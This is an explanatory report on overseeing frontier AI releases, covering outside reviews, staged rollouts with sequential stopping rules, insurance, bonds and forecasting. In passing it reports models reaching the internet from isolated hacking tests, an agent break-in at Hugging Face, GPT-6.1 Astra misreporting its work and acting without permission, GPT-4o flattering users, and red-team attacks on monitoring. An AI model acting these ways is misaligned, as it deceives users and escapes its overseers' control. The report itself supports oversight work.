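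Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. METR published its assessment of the pace of research a week after finishing, whereas the review based on the written report had been 97 days out of date. But readers could not check the conclusion because, according to METR, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

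Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. A law could give AI reviewers the same protection and the right to see a model before staff start using it. Without that right, even reviewers who finish before the public release may be too late to inform the decision to use the model internally.

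Continuing access also lets reviewers examine things that outlast a single model. If a company keeps the same monitoring for its next model, evidence about that monitoring still applies, even though the record for the model itself starts again. METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, and one of its staff did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research in a project published in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how four developers were using AI agents internally.

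Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers start. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models reached the internet during hacking tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In its March review of the same model, METR (2026) had drawn some confidence from several weeks of public use without major incidents. The January incident happened in a test, not in public use, so this observation may have been accurate, but the incident was missing from the record known at the time.

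Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that reviewers also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would let a second reviewer check the first, and automation makes it practical to run them on every version. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read all 481 million.

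The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four is a very small sample. A scan that missed a fifth of incidents would still find all four 41% of the time, and at the 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could be as high as 53%. Anthropic could get a much better estimate within days by hiding several hundred realistic examples among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds. The estimate would be better still if outsiders wrote the examples, because the people who built the scan would probably leave out the same cases it misses.

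## Gradual release with stopping rules set in advance

Some faults appear only in ordinary use, so even good tests will miss them. To limit how many people encounter such a fault before anyone notices it, a developer can first give the new model to a small share of users. It then compares their results with those of people still using the old model and expands access only if the comparison looks good.

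Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million sessions a day, and a new model causes harm in 3 of every 10,000. Reports of harm take three days to arrive, and restoring the old model takes another day. Over those four days, releasing the new model to everyone would lead to 120,000 harmful sessions, while releasing it to 1% of users would lead to 1,200. The developer loses little evidence by starting small, because 1% of the traffic is still a million sessions a day.

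A developer that first releases a new model to 1% of users can take just days to find out whether it does more harm than the old one in that group. Complaints, cancellations and lawsuits across the whole market would also show whether the model is worse, but that could take months or years.

### From the first users to everyone

Software companies call the first stage a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how the video company Netflix does it. Netflix randomly gives some users the new version and others a copy of the old one, then watches for differences. For an AI model, the procedure would have five steps:

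1. Choose the users. The developer picks people at random, and each person keeps the same model throughout.
2. Choose the signals. These might be user complaints, actions an agent took without permission, and problems that reviewers find in a random sample of sessions.
3. Fix the stopping rule. Before seeing any data, the developer writes down how much evidence will halt the release and how much will let it grow.
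4. Expand in stages, for example from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone.
5. Hold or reverse. If the evidence is unclear, the share of users stays where it is. If it meets the rule for halting, everyone goes back to the old model, which has to be still running.

The group on the old model shows how often harm normally occurs, a rate that investigators of AI incidents usually have to guess. Incomplete reporting is also less of a problem, because if users report only 6% of harms in both groups, the comparison takes longer but stays fair. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a test for canary releases that compares event counts between groups while allowing for changes in usage over the day.

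### Wald's sequential test

The usual stopping rule comes from a wartime complaint about wasted ammunition. When the US Navy was comparing two projectile designs, statisticians told it to fire a fixed number of rounds, such as 1,000, before drawing a conclusion. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis passed the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published a solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

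Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses after every observation. Let *p*₀ be an acceptable rate of harm and *p*₁ a worse one. After *m* sessions, *n* of them harmful, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = (*p*₁/*p*₀)^*n* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*m* − *n*).

This is how many times more probable the results are under the worse rate than under the acceptable one. Let α be the tolerated chance of halting an acceptable model and β the tolerated chance of clearing a worse one. The developer then follows a rule with two boundaries:

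- halt if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α
- expand if Λ ≤ β/(1 − α)
- otherwise keep watching.

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. If the acceptable rate of harmful sessions is 1 in 10,000 and the worse rate is 3 in 10,000, each harmful session triples the likelihood ratio and each harmless one lowers it by about 0.02%. The developer can turn the rule into a table before the release starts.

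| Harmful sessions so far | Halt if they all fall within the first | Expand if there are no more by session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14,700 |
| 1 | – | 20,200 |
| 2 | – | 25,700 |
| 3 | 1,760 | 31,200 |
| 4 | 7,250 | 36,700 |
| 5 | 12,700 | 42,200 |

If the worse rate is true, the average number of sessions needed is about

[(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / information rate = 2.65 / 0.00013 ≈ 20,000,

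where the information rate is in nats per session. At a million sessions a day, that is roughly half an hour. Clearing an acceptable model takes about 29,000 sessions, or 42 minutes. A test with a fixed sample and the same error rates would need about 52,000 sessions either way.

Like the earlier incident counts, this figure is a minimum for any test with these error rates, and the real average is somewhat higher. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) sets out this lower bound, which is a result of Wald's.

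### Why repeated looks mislead

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Checking every day and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Even five evenly spaced checks raise it to about 14%.

Lindon and colleagues tested how often repeated checking causes false alarms by simulating 100 canary releases in which the two versions were identical. They ran the tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 releases, while their own sequential test gave none. They had seen Netflix developers check repeatedly in this way, and they warn that false alarms make people stop trusting the test.

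Their test is one of a modern family called anytime-valid tests, whose error rate stays within the stated limit however often anyone checks the results and whenever they stop. Many of these tests rely on Ville's inequality, which can be illustrated with a gambler. Someone who starts with $1, never borrows and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If a model causes harm at exactly the acceptable rate, the likelihood ratio behaves like that gambler's money, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

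Fischer and Ramdas explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) that boundaries of 20 and 1/20 guarantee that each of the two error rates is at most 5%. Wald's boundaries of 19 and 1/19 guarantee only that the two rates add up to no more than 10%. The difference hardly matters here, but a company that wants to promise a regulator a particular error rate should use the stricter pair.

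At Netflix, the sequential test took 11 seconds to find a bug that stopped videos from playing on some devices, and 65 seconds to find a slower start to playback. The company's older method would have taken half an hour or more. Both faults were common and the software logged them immediately, but many harms from AI models are uncommon and hard to log.

### How rare a harm can a gradual release catch?

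The time needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. The table uses the same 5% error rates and a million sessions a day, and assumes the worse rate is the true one.

| Acceptable rate | Worse rate | Average sessions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 20,000 | Half an hour |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 2 million | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 200 million | 7 months |
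| 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 2 billion | 5.6 years |

With this much traffic, a developer could distinguish a rate of 3 harmful sessions in 7 million from 1 in 7 million during a two-week preview, about as long as the one for GPT-5.6. Most leading models would be removed from ChatGPT before a test for harms at the one-in-100-million level was finished.

In every row, the developer sees about six harmful sessions before it halts the release, regardless of traffic. A developer can accept six wrong invoices to discover a fault, but not six attacks on water supplies, so for catastrophic harms it has to base the stopping rule on near misses instead, such as an agent trying to get round its controls.

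### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI already used small trials when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025, but it measured the wrong thing. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

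The small trial before launch relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on a new reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval. If OpenAI had followed a stopping rule based on those signals, it would have expanded the release.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) for some time, but none of the required pre-launch tests measured it. Expert testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI's managers gave more weight to its good metrics. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the model after widespread complaints that it endorsed delusions and destructive ideas.

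A slower rollout could still have helped. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If the update had stayed at 1% of users over that weekend, it would have reached at most about 5 million people, and enough of them would probably still have complained for OpenAI to notice.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems like this, even if trial results looked good. It also planned an early phase in which volunteers could give feedback. Volunteers may notice more than ordinary users do, but they are less likely to be the lonely or distressed people a flattering model harms most.

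### Restricted releases in 2026

The restricted releases of 2026 mostly addressed a different danger, that users might attack other people's computers. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect important software, through its *Project Glasswing* programme. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported an expansion to about 200 organisations, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access.

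A week later Anthropic released two versions, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). The company had made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

That condition is reasonable for misuse, but it is much vaguer than a stopping rule, because Anthropic decides what counts as sufficient. The two months with vetted defenders also gave little evidence about how well the safeguards would work after public release, because those users have little reason to attempt the crimes the safeguards are supposed to prevent. Doubts about Fable 5's safeguards led to its suspension three days after general release.

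OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. In August the company paused parts of its work on the model over its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of its kind. The rollout began on 3 September with selected cybersecurity and business customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

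Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI cancelled the release on 28 September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, 2026). Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, explains that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and pressed ahead without asking permission. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the cancelled release would have taken place. That is a modest delay, though a company further behind its rivals might find it harder to accept.

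### Harms that early stages miss

A gradual release could easily miss a fault like GPT-6.1's dishonesty, because a user who wrongly believes that an agent has finished a job may give it a good rating. Reviewers can compare the agent's report with its logs, but they can't read every session. If they check one in a hundred, the half-hour test takes two days.

Delayed harm can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a harm takes three months on average to appear, with some cases much quicker than others. At the end of a two-week stage, only about 7% of the harm it caused would be visible. A model that harms 3 users in 10,000 would seem to harm 0.2 in 10,000, and a developer using a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would expand the release. With a control group, the same delay affects both groups, so the developer could still reach the right answer but would need about 14 times as many sessions.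 If no cases appear before the second month, as might happen with emotional dependence on a chatbot, a two-week stage would miss the harm even with a control group.

A quick result can also be unrepresentative. A half-hour test covers only the people awake and online in that half hour, so it makes sense to run tests for at least a week, whatever the early results are.

Small trials can also miss problems that depend on scale. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how they behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. A trial with 1% of users might include too few agents to start passing messages to each other, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

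### Published weights and internal use

A stopping rule cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights, but a developer can still publish in stages. OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, then larger ones, ending with the full model in November. The company could look for misuse of each version before publishing the next. OpenAI now presents gradual release as central to its approach to safety. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 in describing this approach.

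Alternatively, a developer could offer a model through its own servers for a few weeks before publishing the weights. This would reveal faults that appear in ordinary use, but not what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

Internal use comes before all of these stages and needs its own stopping rule. In the Hugging Face case, a written rule could have halted any run in which an agent reached the internet from an isolated environment, until someone outside the team approved a restart. It would have applied from about 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI reports that on 28 August it restarted one of the training runs it had delayed after the incident, under stricter requirements. For Astra, it also encrypted the saved copies of the model, according to its *Safety overview*.

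### Who should enforce the rule?

Managers who want to override a halt will often have a good argument. Suppose one new model in a hundred is worse than the old one. With 5% error rates, only 16% of halts would be correct, so a manager who calls the alarm false will usually be right. The best response is to repeat the test on a fresh group of the same size. If the second test also triggers a halt, the chance that the model is worse rises to 78%. For common harms, the repeat takes about another half hour. The developer can write it into the rule beforehand, which is much more reliable than a manager's judgment on the day, under commercial pressure.

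Software can halt the release automatically, as long as the people responsible for the launch can't restart it by themselves. Clinical trials often go further by having an independent committee examine the results as they come in, usually without showing them to the company, and recommend whether to stop. METR's team at Anthropic could do something similar if it had live data from each release and the power to stop it.

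Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. California's Senate Bill 53 already lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so a stopping rule written into that framework would be enforceable. But the $1 million maximum fine is far less than a leading company could gain by launching a few weeks earlier, and the company can amend the framework.

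A regulator with the power to order a halt would be a stronger check. When the US government had Fable 5 suspended, it had not agreed with Anthropic beforehand on what evidence would justify a suspension or how Anthropic could end one. If developers had to file their stopping rules before a release, officials could check the data against a known threshold. They would still need access to the data and enough expertise to notice when a company has chosen signals that would never trigger a halt.

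## Insurance, bonds and forecasts

No gradual release lasts long enough to measure a harm that happens once in a billion sessions. Insurers can still price that harm in a premium, and forecasters can estimate its probability, nearly always before the decision deadline. Finding out whether those numbers are accurate is much harder, because the outcome may be years away.

### How an insurer sets a premium

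To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. It then adds its running costs and a return on the capital it holds in case of a bad year. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, as Trout explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. The expected loss is $100,000 per company. If the failures are independent, the insurer will almost never have more than 19 claims in a year, so it needs about $90 million of capital beyond the expected losses. If that capital costs 8% a year, it adds roughly $7,000 to each premium. If all the companies use the same model and would fail together, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs $9.9 billion of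 capital beyond it, which adds $792,000 to each premium. Insurers may therefore refuse to cover AI even when they can estimate the average loss fairly well.

An insurer also has to decide how far to trust a company's own record. The usual method blends that record with the average for similar companies:

estimate = *Z* × own average + (1 − *Z*) × group average, where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

*Z* is the credibility weight and *n* is the number of years of data. The constant *k* is the year-to-year variance of a single company's losses divided by the variance of true average losses across companies. If the two standard deviations are $30 million and $10 million, *k* is 9, and a developer's first year of data makes up 10% of the insurer's estimate. If the developer had no losses that year and the group average is $20 million, the insurer expects $18 million next year. The developer's own record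 makes up half of the estimate only after nine years, and less than half by then if the insurer discards part of the record whenever a new model comes out.

Rare losses make *k* much larger. If half of all developers have one incident a year and half have three, *k* is 2, and a single year of a developer's record gets a third of the weight. If those rates are per century instead, *k* is 200, and a year gets about 0.5% of the weight.

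Insurers therefore look for other evidence of how careful a company is. According to the Cato Institute, they use detailed application forms and site inspections to offer careful customers lower premiums. Insurers also have to limit moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the damage. Trout's list of their methods includes making the customer pay part of each loss, monitoring its behaviour and refusing claims if it broke the policy's conditions.

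Conditions on insurance cover can influence a model's release in a way that past claims cannot. An insurer could make cover for each new model depend on a set of tests. But policies usually run for a year, so a condition that applied only at renewal would miss most new models.

### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most insurance for AI was unintentional. Ordinary policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout reports that brokers expected such policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far, including false statements by chatbots. Courts also tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous.

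Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* discusses how new exclusions are changing insurance coverage for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for harm from generative AI. Jones Day (2026) expects it to spread widely because insurers rely heavily on these forms. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion, which according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, that wording could exclude a claim because a supplier had used AI.

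It is still unclear how many customers have lost cover. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that insurers were filing exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely they were using them until renewals came in. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Her company sells evidence for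 pricing AI risks, so it would benefit if insurers came to see this as a problem.

New policies are filling some of the gap. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI system's performance falls well below its initial measured level. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, launched AIUC-1, an audit standard for AI agents. Certified companies must repeat technical tests at least every three months, which is frequent for an audit, but a leading developer may release a new model between tests. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a faster approach from Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents continuously, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

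Repeated errors are hard to insure even when a policy mentions AI. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing about the London market, note that it can be difficult to decide whether many errors by one tool form a single claim. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 errors costing $50,000 each, and the policyholder pays the first $100,000 of every claim. The insurer owes nothing if each error is a separate claim, but $49.9 million if they all form one claim, unless the policy has a lower limit.

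Very little insurance is available for the largest harms. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover in total, and that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

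Trout proposes requiring leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own jointly, which would give each a financial reason to check on the others. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer of its own, since the risk would stay with the developer. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an obvious interest in compulsory insurance, but the paper also covers cases in which insurers failed. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophes they have thought of reasonably well, but price others very badly.

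### Did compulsory insurance make nuclear power safer?

Nuclear power is the most relevant precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American reactor operators to buy insurance and limited their liability to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current terms. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and the premium for a site with one reactor averages about $1.1 million a year. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

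The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the US nuclear industry's total liability for a one-reactor accident at about $16.3 billion, including a surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

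The scheme can pay victims quickly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all.

Nuclear insurance premiums also provided an early estimate of accident risk. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) estimated the chance of a serious accident from an average premium of $800,000. If 60% of the premium paid for administration and a serious accident would cost the insurers about $35 million, the implied yearly chance was 0.4 × 0.8/35, or about 0.9% per reactor. That was thirty times the regulator's estimate. Trout cites a 1981 study in which premiums implied serious core damage once in 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate was once in 20,000. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* also concluded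 that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

The insurers' success is less clear in hindsight. Since 1979, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas a rate of one meltdown per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. Reactors may have become much safer after Three Mile Island, or the insurers may have been too pessimistic. In an article for the Cato Institute (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes doubts that premiums reflect such precise knowledge, and calls the problem "symmetric ignorance". He applies the same criticism to his own published estimate of the industry's subsidy.

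Some evidence suggests that the insurance encouraged safety. Insurers inspect the plants, and in the 1980s they could cut a premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30% depending on a reactor's safety performance. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings agree with other measures of safety, and Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, also finds a relationship between premiums and safety. But the sums are small. At today's average premium, the difference between the largest discount and the largest surcharge would be about $550,000 a year, while Dubin and Rothwell assumed that one set of safety improvements cost $17 million.

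The shared layer gives individual operators even less reason to take care, because the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same as everyone else. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that pooling removes any incentive to consider the dangers of a particular plant. In Dubin and Rothwell's model, an operator facing equal payments of $5 million per reactor after an accident would wait 3.81 years to install the safety improvements. Raising the payment to $65 million would shorten the wait only to 3.58 years. Adding a 30% discount for operators that install the improvements would shorten it to 1.65 years.

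On this evidence, Price-Anderson did more to cap liability and guarantee compensation than to improve safety. Heyes found little or no hard evidence on whether the cap made operators careless, partly because regulators also inspect them. Operators also have a lot to lose from an accident on their own site. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, some 14 times what the insurers paid to the public. An AI developer whose model helps someone attack a stranger has no comparable loss to its own property, so its insurance premium would have to provide more of the incentive to be careful.

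*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers layered nuclear insurance as a model for AI, but warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. There are also far fewer AI developers to share the cost. If five developers had to provide the $15 billion that 95 reactor owners share, each would owe $3 billion. Dubin and Rothwell's result suggests that each developer's share should depend heavily on how safe it is.

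### Bonds posted before release

A regulator could instead make a developer set money aside before releasing a model. With escrow, a neutral third party holds the money and returns it after an agreed period if the model has caused no harm. With a surety bond, a bank or insurer guarantees the payment and can then try to recover it from the developer.

Either arrangement addresses the judgment-proof problem because the money remains available if the developer goes bankrupt. In the earlier liability example, a developer with $1 billion in assets treated its possible liability for a $10 billion harm as a $184 million cost. A $5 billion bond would put five times as much money at stake and raise the deterrent to $920 million. The developer could not post that much itself, so part of the deterrent would apply to its backers, who would have good reason to inspect the model before lending the money.

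A bond backed only by the developer's own promise achieves very little. American mining companies must guarantee the cost of restoring land, but some states let financially strong companies do this without collateral. When the coal company Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, Wyoming held $411 million of such promises. The state's first settlement gave it a priority claim to just $61 million.

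Bonds also cost new companies much more than established ones. Suppose a release requires $1 billion in escrow, which earns 4% interest. An established developer that can raise money at 8% loses $40 million a year, while a new company whose investors expect 20% loses $160 million. If each release needed its own five-year bond and releases came every 60 days, after five years a developer would have about 30 bonds outstanding, totaling $30 billion. One standing bond per company would be cheaper, but a single accident could use up the money meant to cover all its models.

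A bond can also penalize a developer faster than a lawsuit can if the contract specifies exactly when the developer loses money. For example, the developer might forfeit $50 million whenever an agent reaches the internet from an isolated test, even if nobody is hurt. Penalizing near misses would also give staff a reason to hide them, so someone outside the company would need access to the logs.

### Forecasting tournaments

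Forecasters can estimate a risk without putting up capital. In a tournament, many people answer the same questions with probabilities, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A common score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and reports *q* expects a score of 0.1 ln *q* + 0.9 ln(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* is 10%, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

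Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average scores against the professionals, where zero would mean equal accuracy.

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
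| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are in hundredths of a nat. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

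Other contests suggest that the gap has nearly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, an open contest. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but AFP (2026) reports that AI systems went on to finish first and second.

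A bot can answer hundreds of questions about a new model on the day the model is finished, which no panel of people could do. Checking the answers takes longer. Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* on 2 September, about three months after the last question closed.

### Why conditional prices need not show causation

In a prediction market, the price of a $1 contract on an event estimates the event's probability. In a conditional market, traders might bet on whether a model will cause a serious incident within six months if its developer releases it, and get their money back if the developer doesn't. The price then estimates the chance of an incident among the cases in which the developer releases the model, which can differ from the effect of releasing it.

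Suppose 80% of new models are safe, with a 1% chance of an incident, and 20% are risky, with a 20% chance. The developer releases every safe model, but its private tests stop three quarters of the risky ones. The chance of an incident given release is

(0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20)/0.85 ≈ 2.1%.

If the developer released every model, the chance would be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 4.8%. A price of 2.1 cents would be correct, but a regulator who took it as proof that the tests were unnecessary and dropped them would more than double the risk. Similarly, traders might expect more incidents after an emergency shutdown than without one, because officials order shutdowns when they see signs of trouble.

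If a lottery decided a small share of releases and bets on all other releases were refunded, the developer's private knowledge could not distort the price. Nobody should release a possibly catastrophic model by lottery, but a developer could randomly choose between two acceptable options, such as starting with 1% or 10% of users. Traders would have less reason to research carefully, however, because most of their bets would be refunded.

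### Scoring without waiting for the outcome

Some scoring methods reward forecasters before the outcome is known. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If people expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

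*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of reciprocal scoring by Ezra Karger and colleagues. The first randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or no such reward. People scored reciprocally were slightly less accurate than those scored against outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources. The result is promising, although according to the review, the set-up was closer to scoring people against a substitute for the outcome than to having two groups predict each other. The second study showed how to use the method when nobody can observe the outcome, so it could not test accuracy.

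Peer prediction rewards people for what their answers reveal about other people's answers. In one version, by the psychologist Dražen Prelec, everyone gives an answer and guesses what share of the others will give each answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted score higher. Suppose 20% of a company's engineers call a model unsafe, but the engineers' typical guess was 10%. Those who called it unsafe score ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, while those who called it safe score ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. In theory, people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do, so they should expect an honest answer to score highest.

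In a 2012 survey, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec told some psychologists that donations to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by this kind of score. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) used the same principle to combine answers to factual questions. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. People who know it isn't still expect most others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. Across several sets of questions, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

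None of these methods works if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose two groups of forecasters read the same company risk report and put the chance of an accident at 1%, when it is really 10%. Reciprocal scoring would give them all high scores, and a forecaster who knew the true figure would score better by reporting 1% than 10%. Prelec's approach can help when a minority is informed, but not when nobody has the right information.

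AI forecasters could make shared errors more common, because many bots rely on the same few models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 of them is only about as good as averaging two independent forecasters. Organisers can partly check for this by mixing in questions whose answers will soon be known.

### Do good forecasters know more about rare, distant events?

A good record on short-term questions shows that a forecaster can weigh news and use past frequencies well, but it may show much less about their skill at forecasting events with no past frequency. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Expertise can therefore improve long-term forecasts in some subjects, but it is hard to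 know in advance which ones.

The evidence on forecasting AI is discouraging. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert on AI risk put it at 3%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. When the organisers later scored the short-term questions, they found no relationship between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

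Forecasts of rare events also take far more questions to test. If a kind of event happens half the time, it takes about 34 independent questions to reach 20:1 odds that a forecaster who says 50% is better than one who says 30%. If it happens 1% of the time, it takes about 210 to tell a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%. If it happens 0.1% of the time, it takes more than 2,000 to tell a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 0.01%.

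Forecasters could build a more useful record by predicting near misses, such as whether an agent running on a new model will escape an isolated test within 60 days. If five developers each released a leading model every two months, one question per release would produce 30 results a year. Telling a forecaster who says 50% from one who says 30% would then take a little over a year. Telling forecasters apart would take about seven years for 1% events and about 70 years for events ten times rarer.

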